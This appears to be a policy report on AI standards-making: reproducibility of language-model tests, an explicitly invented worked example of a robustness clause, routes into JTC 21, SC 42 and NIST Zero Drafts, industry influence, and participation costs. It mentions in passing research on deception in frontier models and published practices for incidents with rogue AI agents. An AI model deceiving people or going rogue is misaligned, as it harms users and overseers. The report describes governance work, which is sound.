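Classical reproducibility assumes a stable item, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. Fixing the random seed and software versions can make the outputs identical, but users may never encounter those conditions. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. Individual answers could differ between runs, as long as the measured property, such as the share of consistent recommendations, stayed within declared limits.

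In one test procedure, the tester first takes a baseline measurement with fixed seeds and versions. The tester then changes conditions in a controlled way that reflects real use, such as varying the prompts or adding noise to the inputs, and measures how much the result changes. Laboratories report confidence intervals and the variance across runs and hardware. The provider declares which components behave randomly, so that laboratories know how much variation to expect, and supplies a packaged test environment so that others can rerun the test.

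This is a sensible adaptation, and a committee could write most of it as verifiable requirements. But Bisconti and Galisai argue for it on general grounds and present no interlaboratory study that tests it. Someone also has to choose the variations, and a provider will naturally prefer mild ones. If every laboratory runs the same packaged environment, their results will agree more closely, but partly because they share software, and any error in the package will affect all the results. At least one laboratory should therefore build the test independently from the written method.

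Stability also does not establish *validity*, since a test can give the same number everywhere without measuring the property it is supposed to measure.

Bisconti and Galisai propose sectoral profiles, which would set the declared limits and pass marks. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest that standards require a staged release, in which the provider gradually gives more users access to the system and watches for early signs of harm. Providers would also collect their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

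Sectors without a profile are a problem because each provider would in effect set its own limit. The Directives let suppliers of complex products declare performance figures that the standard does not fix, but not for health and safety requirements. A horizontal AI standard that left every number to the provider would be hard to reconcile with that exclusion.

### From paper to clause

The invented paper on job applications starts with the finding that 84% of pairs received the same recommendation. To prepare this result for a committee, the researchers write a protocol that defines the score, the instructions to the model, the settings and the treatment of unusable answers. They then recruit eight laboratories in different countries and choose five screening models. They borrow these numbers from chemistry so that they can cite a precedent if a committee member asks why they stopped at eight.

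The first round produces the standard deviations used above, 1 point within laboratories and 3 between them. The researchers look for the cause and find that some laboratories reworded the applications much more freely than others. They write rules for rewording and build a large pool of pairs that human reviewers have checked. In the second round, each laboratory draws its pairs at random from this pool.

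The between-laboratory standard deviation drops to 1 point. The reproducibility standard deviation is then 1.41 points and the reproducibility limit 4.0, so a difference of 5 points is now larger than laboratory variation would normally produce. All valid results are published, including those from laboratories excluded as outliers. Part of the pool has to stay secret, or providers could train their models on it, and some organisation will have to pay to keep it secret and up to date.

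A working group could then draft the following clause:

> **7.3 Stability under rewording.** The provider shall measure the stability of the system's recommendations by the method in Annex B. The result shall exceed the minimum in the applicable sectoral standard by at least 2.3 percentage points. The provider shall repeat the measurement after any change to the model, its instructions or its settings. The provider should also measure stability on applications from its own customers. NOTE: Rewording can change a recommendation even if the content of the application stays the same.

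Annex B, which is normative, contains the full method. The margin of 2.3 points above the minimum comes from the interlaboratory study and is 1.645 times the reproducibility standard deviation, so a system exactly at the minimum would pass only about 5% of the time. After the first round, the margin would have had to be 5.2 points. If the sectoral standard for recruitment sets a minimum of 90%, a system needs a score of 92.3% to pass, and the model in the original paper clearly fails.

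In Annex Z, the row for the robustness requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act cites clause 7.3. It omits Annex B because that annex contains only a test method, and it omits the sectoral standard because Annex Z may not refer to other standards. The row lists coverage as partial because the clause covers rewording but not scanning errors, missing pages or hostile inputs.

An assessor who checks clause 7.3 would inspect a record with these contents:

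- the model version, instructions, settings and date of the test
- the identifiers of the pairs drawn from the pool, with every output, including unusable ones
- the score, its calculation and the minimum that applied
- any departure from the method in Annex B, with reasons
- a log of later changes to the system and the repeat measurements that followed them

Much of this should already exist, because Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers to keep test logs and signed, dated test reports. The assessor can compare the tested version with the one on sale and recalculate the score from the raw outputs. A second laboratory can also repeat the test with a new sample from the pool. Its result should normally be within 4 percentage points of the provider's, so if the provider reported 93% and the laboratory gets 88%, the provider would need to explain the difference.

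## By which routes can a researcher get a result into a standard?

A clause like the one on reworded job applications has no effect until someone puts it before a working group. A researcher can do that by joining the committee, working with an organisation that already has a seat on it, or writing in from outside.

### Joining through a national body

Most experts enter through a *national mirror committee*, the group inside a national standards body that follows an international or European committee. Its members discuss the drafts and decide how the country votes. They can also ask the national body to nominate them to a working group. In the United States, the mirror committee for SC 42 is INCITS/AI, which the private sector leads.

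A researcher with a test method usually gains more from nomination to a working group than from a say in the national vote, because nominated experts take part in the drafting. Experts in SC 42's working groups are supposed to give purely technical advice and leave national interests aside, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024). A mirror committee member without a nomination can still write comments, but the comments reach the working group only if the country adopts them.

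JTC 21 has publicly asked for more people to take part. James Davenport of the University of Bath chairs its working group on engineering, which is responsible for the standards on datasets and bias. In June 2025, he told researchers to ask their national standards body to nominate them, and said the group especially needed input on how organisations govern datasets over their life cycle (Davenport 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). Although the UK is outside the EU, British experts can help write standards for an EU law because the British Standards Institution still belongs to CEN and CENELEC.

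An American or Indian researcher has no national body in the European system. They can still contribute by, for example, working on an SC 42 text that JTC 21 later adopts, although JTC 21 has declined to develop some of its key AI Act standards with ISO and IEC.

### Liaison and the European stakeholder organisations

An organisation that works across borders can apply for *liaison* status, which lets it send experts and comments to a committee but not vote. The ISO/IEC Directives in force before October 2026 had three categories. Organisations in category A followed a committee's work as a whole and could nominate experts to its working groups, those in category B only received information, and those in category C contributed to a single working group. Applicants for categories A and B generally had to be non-profit bodies with members worldwide or across a broad region, and two-thirds of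 the participating members (P-members) voting had to accept them. A university department would probably not qualify, so an academic is more likely to use this route through a scientific society or consortium that already has liaison status.

EU law also recognises a few organisations that speak for groups with little presence in standards work. Three of them take part in JTC 21: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for trade unions and SBS for small firms. They can contribute to drafts but don't vote. They also need experts, some of whom are academics. ETUC reports that Malcolm Fisk, a professor of ageing at the University of Central Lancashire, is an ANEC expert in the committee's strategic advisory group.

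The route works best for research that matches an organisation's cause. A researcher who studies how chatbots mislead older customers could approach ANEC, and one who tests hiring tools could approach ETUC. It's less obvious who would sponsor a researcher working on deception in frontier models.

### Writing in from outside

People outside the national standards bodies can comment on a European draft during its public enquiry, and the website of their country's standards body explains how to get the text and send comments. Comment periods are short and tend to fall close together. In early 2026, consultations on four AI texts closed within four weeks of each other, the first of them before February. They were on the AI Act's quality management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, event logging in AI systems, and human oversight.

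The national body decides how to use a comment, and the committee can reject it. A short comment that proposes replacement wording and cites the evidence probably has the best chance of being accepted, because the people resolving hundreds of comments have no time to draft a clause from a paper.

Davenport also offered a less formal route: emailing suggestions and papers directly to him as convenor. Anyone can do this, and the material can reach the group while it is still writing. According to his slides, the group welcomed help with the section on measures of bias in the draft standard on bias, and it had no text for Article 10(5) of the AI Act.

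That provision lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. Davenport gave two reasons for leaving it out: it is a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and the committee lacked prior art and specific knowledge, in particular on how to standardise a phrase such as "cannot be effectively fulfilled". A study that ran the same bias tests on real, synthetic and anonymised records, and measured how many known biases each version missed, would be directly relevant to standardising that phrase.

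However, the sender of a paper can't see the draft or answer objections to the method. Unless the convenor writes back, the sender may never learn whether the group read it.

### Submitting a finished specification

Some organisations write a complete specification themselves and then offer it for adoption. Under the rules that JTC 1 used until October 2026, an outside organisation with approved status could submit its published specification directly to a ballot of national bodies. The Linux Foundation took this route with SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, which ISO and IEC published as ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021.

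The submitter keeps far more control over the content, because the text skips the stages in which a working group normally rewrites it. But the document must be stable and complete, and the organisation must have the standing to submit it. A consortium such as MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks, is much better placed to submit than a single laboratory. The unified Directives have since replaced the JTC 1 rules, so anyone planning a submission needs to check the current conditions.

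### NIST's Zero Drafts

NIST has been piloting a route that starts before any standards body has opened a project. It writes a thorough draft standard, called a *Zero Draft*, with public input and then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. NIST presented the idea at a symposium in September 2024, according to CADE's *NIST launches AI standards ‘Zero Drafts’ pilot project*, and launched the pilot in March 2025.

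NIST designed the process to address two complaints that are hard to resolve together, since people wanted both faster AI standards and contributions from many kinds of experts who don't normally take part. For each subject, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft, revises it and submits the result. It limited the pilot to topics with a "science-backed body of work" and offered four. It chose documentation and testing, and set aside technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarking, and terminology for AI system structures.

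In July 2025, NIST published its testing outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), with comments due by 12 September. The outline describes a general framework and leaves specific test methods to an appendix, on the grounds that the field is changing too fast to standardise them. When NIST updated its project page in August 2026, the page still listed only this outline.

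NIST's zero draft on documentation is further along. NIST published an outline on 12 September 2025 and took comments until 17 October (Digital Policy Alert, *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation for proposed zero draft*). In July 2026 it released the first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which recommends ways to organise documentation work and provides templates for datasets and models. The templates contain requirements, so an assessor could check a company's published documentation against them. The draft already uses "shall", "should", "may" and "can" as ISO and IEC do, which should save some redrafting later.

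The draft covers models but not the systems built around them, so it leaves out components such as guardrail classifiers, which filter a language model's output. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation practices for whole systems are less mature, and that NIST found no principled way to include some components without including all of them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and said it had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

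NIST saw a "dearth" of work to build on in much the same literature where the Center saw an emerging field. NIST has published no threshold for a "science-backed" topic, so a researcher can't tell in advance how many studies would bring system documentation into scope. The Center also asked NIST to name the subject as future work. The July draft does so, but no public record connects that wording to the request.

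NIST intends to send the finished document to INCITS/AI. If that committee proposes it to SC 42 and SC 42 accepts it, the normal international process begins and members can change anything. In the 2025 testing outline, NIST expected to have "no greater influence" than a typical contributor to a national body. In the 2026 draft, NIST expects to "contribute heavily", but still as one contributor among many.

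Comments on the documentation draft closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST said the next revision might be the final one. By early November, 20 months after the pilot began, NIST had not announced submitting either draft to a standards body.

It's too early to say whether Zero Drafts save time. The first full draft took 16 months, about as long as the ISO committee on commercial data standards allowed for reaching its committee ballot. If SC 42 approved a documentation project in mid-2027, ISO's usual tracks would finish it between late 2028 and mid-2030. A nearly complete text might justify the shortest track, but countries that didn't help write the text may want to reopen it.

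NIST's pilot has done more to open up the drafting. Anyone can comment by email, and outside organisations can hold listening sessions for NIST. NIST says it particularly welcomes proposed replacement text. Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, also lists NIST's AI consortium as a source of input. All submissions become part of the public record, whereas drafts and discussions at JTC 21 are confidential. Comments that arrived after 16 September may still inform NIST's later contributions, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

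### Safety institutes as contributors

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which employ technical staff to test advanced models. Fort argued in 2024 that these institutes should help write international standards, because they have technical expertise, government backing and the ability to bring researchers and companies together. At the time, they had done little of this work, and most had no mandate for it.

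Fort compares three arrangements by how quickly they could respond, how legitimate other countries would find them and how much expertise they would have.

- **Like-minded governments.** The institutes of the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, Britain, Japan and the EU, would write standards among themselves. Fort rates this high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and suggests it for safety thresholds. The group could later submit its texts to SC 42.
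- **The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories.** This would suit standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. It rates medium on speed and legitimacy, and it would need strong political support.
- **SC 42.** Institutes would advise their national standards bodies and try to have their own experts nominated to working groups. The arrangement is slow but has the most legitimacy, and Fort considers it the easiest to put into practice.

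Fort also thinks institutes advising national bodies could reduce the risk of industry capture. That depends on the national bodies listening to them, since the institutes would have no vote of their own in SC 42.

The institutes' joint work since then looks most like the first arrangement. In November 2024 the US institute founded an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its ten members are Kenya and all the Seoul signatories except Germany and Italy. The network has agreed on a list of good practices and open questions for automated evaluations, announced in NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. The list isn't a standard, but it could help a committee see where experts already agree.

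The US institute is part of NIST, and the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In February 2026 CAISI launched an initiative on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three aims: industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards.

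Outsiders had little time to contribute. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told clients that comments on agent security were due on 9 March, submissions for listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption on 20 March, and comments on a paper about agent identity on 2 April. In October, NIST and two US security agencies, CISA and the NSA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, 2026).

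CAISI has also written guidance on evaluations. It took comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft meant to make such tests more valid and reproducible. On 24 November 2026 it opened another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift usually means how much better people perform a task, often a dangerous one, when an AI system helps them. Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the US government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence".

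A researcher with evidence on uplift studies can reach the drafters of CAISI's evaluation guidance now, without joining any organization. That guidance is less certain to become a standard than a Zero Draft is, because someone would first need to turn it into a proposal. NIST writes a Zero Draft in the form of a standard and plans to send it to a named committee.

### Safety organisations on the committees

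Some AI safety organisations already take part in JTC 21. Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. ETUC reports that representatives of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, attended as members of their national delegations. ForHumanity, which develops audit criteria for AI, and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, were among the nonprofits that represented civil society. As delegation members, SaferAI's staff can try to influence a national vote, but they have to persuade the rest of their delegation first.

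The AI Standards Lab, another nonprofit, has focused on drafting text. In 2024 its members published a catalogue of risk sources and risk management measures for general-purpose AI, and placed it in the public domain so that standards writers could copy from it. A committee can't simply paste copyrighted passages into a standard it will sell.

It is much harder to show that either organisation changed an adopted standard. ETUC's account mentions SaferAI's attendance but doesn't attribute any clause to it. To finish the risk management standard sooner, JTC 21's working group set aside some earlier contributions, which it planned to use in a separate risk catalogue from 2026. ETUC doesn't say who wrote them, so they could have come from a safety organisation, a company or a university.

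Published standards don't normally credit individual clauses to their authors either. A contributor who wants their input to be traceable can publish the proposed wording before submitting it, as the AI Standards Lab did with its catalogue, so that others can compare it with the final text. A close match would still be weak evidence of that contributor's influence if several members had proposed similar wording.

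### The routes compared

| Route | Who can use it | When it is open | Vote | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror committee | Experts whom the national body admits | Throughout a project | A share in deciding the national vote | Little |
| Working group | Experts whom a national body or liaison organisation nominates | Mainly while the group writes or revises the draft | None at this level | Little, because drafts are confidential |
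| Liaison | Organisations that the committee accepts | Throughout, depending on the category | None | The organisation's status, but rarely its proposals |
| European stakeholder organisation | Experts whom ANEC, ETUC or SBS chooses | Throughout a project | None | Some reports of attendance |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a CEN-CENELEC member country | A few weeks or months, late in the process | None for the commenter | Little |
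| Paper sent to a convenor | Anyone | Any time, but best before the enquiry | None | Only the paper itself |
| Finished specification | Organisations with the required status | Once the text is stable | None for an outside submitter | Good, because readers can compare the two texts |
| NIST Zero Draft | Anyone | Comment periods before a formal project starts | None | Good, because comments enter the public record |
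| Draft guidance from CAISI | Anyone | Comment periods that NIST announces | None | The draft and later versions |

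## Who sits on the committees, and how far does industry decide the outcome?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Under their code of conduct, participants should not reveal without consent who else attended a meeting or where those people work. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. As a result, even the European Commission, whose officials attend the meetings, has no official figures on how many members work for industry.

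### Counting the members from outside

The most detailed public count comes from *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU. It found 143 people who appeared to belong to JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 universities or think tanks, and 13 civil society. Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. The remaining 29, a fifth of the sample, belonged to none of these groups.

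The researchers searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21", added people whom others described as members, and checked conference speaker profiles. They found 143 people but could not confirm that all of them were members. The Commission had told them that more than 200 experts were involved, so the sample missed at least 57. If the total was 200 and all 143 were members, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on where the other 57 worked.

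A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a much stronger motive to mention a seat on the committee than a civil servant does, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume a bias in who advertises their membership. The count also doesn't cover who attended regularly or whose proposals succeeded.

JTC 21 has also surveyed its own members. Its inclusiveness task group, which ETUC leads, launched a questionnaire in March 2025. The results are on a platform that requires a login, but the European Commission has published one finding, that more than half of the experts come from civil society, public bodies or academia, or are "independents". The Commission does not give the response rate or define "independents".

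This could describe the same committee as the campaign group's figure, although the two seem to conflict. If the 24 consultants in the sample called themselves independents, companies would make up only 38% and everyone else 62%. The Commission's position has also shifted. The European Commission (2025) called inclusiveness a priority in written answers to the campaign group, and Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as accepting that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

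Better figures exist for a few national mirror committees, because some national bodies publish who takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory counted their participants as well.

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (sample) | 143 | 55%, with consultancies | 16%, with think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not reported | More than half | 18% | 4% |
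| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not reported | Not reported |

The national figures probably matter more than the European one, because the mirror committees settle the votes, and ANEC, ETUC and SBS have none.

The companies don't all want the same thing, though. More than half of the corporate representatives in the sample came from European companies, most of which had only one representative. US companies supplied nearly a quarter, with four people from Microsoft, four from IBM and two from Amazon, and Huawei also had four. DEKRA, for example, a German testing company with two representatives, would presumably earn more from strict rules on outside assessment than from weak ones.

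### Influence beyond numbers

A multinational can join the national standards body of every EU country where it has a branch, according to Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC. This gives the company no vote of its own, because only countries vote. Each has one vote in SC 42, while the European formal vote weights them by size. But the company can argue its case in several of the national "mirror committees" that decide how countries vote. A multinational with one employee on each of ten mirror committees could put its case to ten countries and learn early what each would object to, while a start-up with one employee on a single committee could do so in only one country.

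Some of the same people meet again in JTC 21. One expert, who spoke anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory, described people from seven countries supporting very similar positions and said "they all have the same line manager". Dornier, speaking on the record, recalled an expert from one company defending a comment by a colleague in another country's delegation. In meetings, speakers are identified only by name and country, and consultants don't have to declare their clients. A convenor judging whether a group has reached consensus may therefore not know that experts from seven countries who agree all work for the same employer.

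Drafting gives companies a second advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said working groups often start with an open call for contributions, and companies respond with their internal policies. Shrishak said companies that already have a policy can then "set the frame". Much of the text also comes from SC 42. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC documents. The committee's project list named editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards, and six of those editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

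Companies can also afford to keep sending the same people. A mirror committee may list dozens of members, but an officer of one estimated that about 20 follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company can pay someone to be one of those five for years, while many academics and nonprofits have to find the time and money themselves. One nonprofit expert waited nine months to get access to the documents.

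Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed, so the post does not let Microsoft decide a country's vote, but it does allow some discretion. An anonymous JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can abstain in a way that prompts others to object, or support a proposal without enthusiasm.

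In Europe, people from outside the large technology companies also hold some of these posts and can shape the text of a standard. SBS convenes the working group that developed the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, according to the European Commission, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The convenor of the engineering group, James Davenport, is an academic. By contrast, at the time of the campaign group's count, a Huawei executive chaired ISO/IEC's SC 42, and employees of companies such as Nvidia and Fujitsu convened many of its working groups.

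Several developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, have been largely absent from standards work, according to experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed. Corporate Europe Observatory names Google, Microsoft and Amazon as participants in JTC 21, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Affiliations are still confidential, so no public list shows whether either has joined since. If they are still absent, few people on the committee have first-hand experience of training the largest models, although Google's staff could fill part of that gap.

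### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The dispute over the quality management standard comes closest to a documented change of text that outsiders can connect to a particular interest. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies made "a big push" for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management duties. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for its quality management work.

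Other experts objected that 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act covers products. They finally agreed to go through 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the standard elsewhere. The argument delayed the start of work by more than a year.

A related dispute concerned ISO and IEC's definition of risk, which the same expert said would have let a company balance its profits against people's rights. Nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until JTC 21 tried to use it to support a law.

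Some companies wanted 42001 adopted, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. The account of the lobbying rests on one anonymous source, and the Commission confirms only that the standard did not match the Act. Companies also had a legitimate reason to prefer 42001, since it would have let them run one management system in every market.

Even so, industry influenced the debate by writing first. JTC 21 spent more than a year arguing over how far to depart from a text that a corporate employee had edited. Both standards are now published, so a researcher could compare them clause by clause to measure how much of 42001 remains in EN 18286. The comparison would not show who proposed each change, because the minutes and working documents remain confidential.

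Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence is mostly about companies' access to the standards process and their opportunity to influence it. The group does not identify any clause in an AI Act standard that a named company weakened, and the drafts were unfinished when it investigated.

### Three arguments for industry participation

The first is that companies know how AI systems are built. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies will be the main users of those specifications. This is hard to dispute. A committee that writes rules on record keeping, for example, needs to know what a deployed system can log and at what cost. But the argument does not justify any particular share of the seats, and companies hold only part of the relevant knowledge. The engineers of a hiring tool can explain how it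 ranks applicants, but someone who studies discrimination may have a better idea of how the ranking could harm them.

A second argument is that consensus makes it difficult for any one group to push a clause through against sustained opposition. That is true, but consensus protects less well against dilution. Suppose companies oppose a numerical limit that everyone else wants. Neither side can impose its version, and an easy compromise is to change "shall" to "should", or to let each provider choose and document its own limit. Either change gives the companies most of what they wanted.

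The expert who described the 42001 dispute said something similar happened in SC 42. Requirements cost companies money, the expert said, and company lobbying left many ISO/IEC standards with only recommendations. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, also told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer best practice to "enforceable requirements". But a JTC 21 standard that contains only recommendations cannot give companies the presumption of conformity.

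The strongest argument against industry deciding the outcome is that the Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard. It has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, and it checks the AI Act drafts more closely than usual. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its Joint Research Centre reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the standards' structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together.

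The Commission also decided to assess these standards itself instead of relying on outside consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked about a possible conflict of interest at EY, which managed such assessments, worked for several companies in the industry and had people in JTC 21.

But the European Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard followed the proper procedure and matches the law. For example, the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, and a standard might match the law whether it is based on a strict or a lenient reading of that word.

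Rejecting a standard has drawbacks too. The first high-risk rules apply from December 2027, and providers would have no presumption of conformity for the requirements the rejected standard was meant to cover. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" as a substitute. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

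### The Commission's duty of oversight

The Commission's role in checking standards is also a legal duty. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about building materials in Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. One reason was the Commission's supervision of the process, which the Court called "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court added that an overriding public interest justifies public access to harmonised standards that are part of EU law.

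On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both rulings in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. She put 13 questions to the Commission in her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had told the campaign group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law.

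The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the complaint had quoted it incompletely, and accepted that it had to monitor the work and assess the results. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and CEN and CENELEC had to report on progress every six months. Even after a standard was cited, member states and the European Parliament could formally object to it, and the Commission could then restrict or withdraw the citation.

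The Commission was much less willing to make the drafting public. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference, so the Court's ruling on public access did not extend to drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Under this reasoning, the public has a right to read a standard only once it is too late to change it. The Commission replied that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the drafting group has already made most of the technical choices.

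The campaign group had also suggested applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems, along with much of the expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason to let experts with conflicts of interest serve, but they could still be required to name their employers or clients. On disclosure, the Commission said only that the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model would need to be assessed. Standards bodies earn money by selling standards, and it's hard to see how a list of affiliations would reduce those sales.

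Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (30 April 2026) that the Commission had clarified several aspects of its monitoring, but that important questions about transparency remained. The Court had not decided whether the public interest also extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

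Anjinho closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision as finding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. She announced the outcome on 27 November in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

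The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so they do not require CEN and CENELEC to publish a membership list. The inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so a finding of no maladministration does not settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21.

A change in the law could have a greater effect. The Commission's October 2026 proposal on standardisation would oblige European and national standards bodies to do more to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It would also add requirements on transparency and accountability. The new law would replace the 2012 regulation that now sets the rules on participation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

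In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards and two other business associations welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small companies. Whatever the final text, JTC 21 will probably finish most of its current drafts under the existing confidentiality rules.

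## What does taking part cost an academic or nonprofit researcher?

A researcher at a German public university pays nothing for a seat on a national standards committee, and one at a Belgian university pays €320 a year. The working time is a larger burden than the fee. Somebody has to fund it, and it earns an academic little credit.

### Fees, standards and travel

Each national body sets its own fees. In Germany, DIN charges by the number of committee seats one person holds, from €1,320 a year for one or two seats to €15,840 for 15 or more (Wernicke, *FINA25*, 2024). Staff of universities and public research organisations are exempt. DIN's *Anpassung der Finanzierung* (2024) also exempts experts who represent private consumers. Other small nonprofits could save money by joining DIN. In 2025, membership cost €400 for an organisation with two to ten staff and included a discount that covered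 the €1,320 fee.

The table also includes Belgian prices from NBN's *Join us!* and American prices from INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees*. The American figures apply to a committee on digital product passports, so the AI committee's fees may differ.

| Country | Usual yearly fee | University researcher | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €1,320 per expert, for one or two seats | Free at public institutions | €1,320, or €400 through membership for a very small group |
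| Belgium | €640 for the first committee | €320 | Free for groups that defend workers, consumers or the environment |
| United States | $8,500 per organisation for large companies | $2,500 | $2,500, with waivers possible |

An AI safety group in Belgium would have to persuade NBN that its work counts as defending consumers or workers. In France, UNM's *Tarif commissions 2026* (2026) lists fees for mechanical engineering committees, such as €1,275 for gas turbines and €2,875 for geometrical specification. Unusually, Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS, charges only people who enrol in a committee and then don't take an active part.

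American membership fees apply per organisation, so several researchers could share one membership. The Boost Foundation, which supports a collection of C++ software libraries, lets individuals join the C++ standards committee under its membership at no charge, though they pay for their own travel. An AI safety nonprofit could presumably do the same for academics.

Leading a working group costs more than joining one. DIN's sample budgets put the secretariat of a European or international working group at about €13,000 to €28,000 a year, and outside funders must cover at least half. A nonprofit that wanted DIN to run a new group on AI evaluations, for example, would need at least €6,500 to €14,000 a year, alone or with partners. In return, Wernicke promises funders influence through key positions and early access to information.

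The standards also cost money. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) reports a price of about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, or nearly $180 each. Committee members see the drafts they work on, but a draft often relies on other standards. Stakeholder organisations that EU law recognises, such as ANEC and ETUC, can read those other standards online, but not international standards, even ones that CEN or CENELEC has adopted.

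Harmonised standards may become cheaper. Guillaume Roty, who heads the European Commission's standards policy unit, said the EU Court's rulings on public access mean that standards should also be free. His remarks are reported in *Expert hearing*, from the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups. But *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that standards bodies use sales income to run committees and check quality. If they lose that income, they might raise the fees for taking part.

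Researchers usually have to fund their own travel too. *Participating in the meetings of mirror committees*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, says that participants normally cover the cost of attending European and international meetings. JTC 21's four-day plenary in Copenhagen was its 13th, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). That is nearly three plenaries a year since 2021, and the committee's working groups also meet separately.

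### Eighteen months to learn, five hours a week to do it

One expert interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable in the standards process. Another said that some people, paid generously by large technology companies, spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

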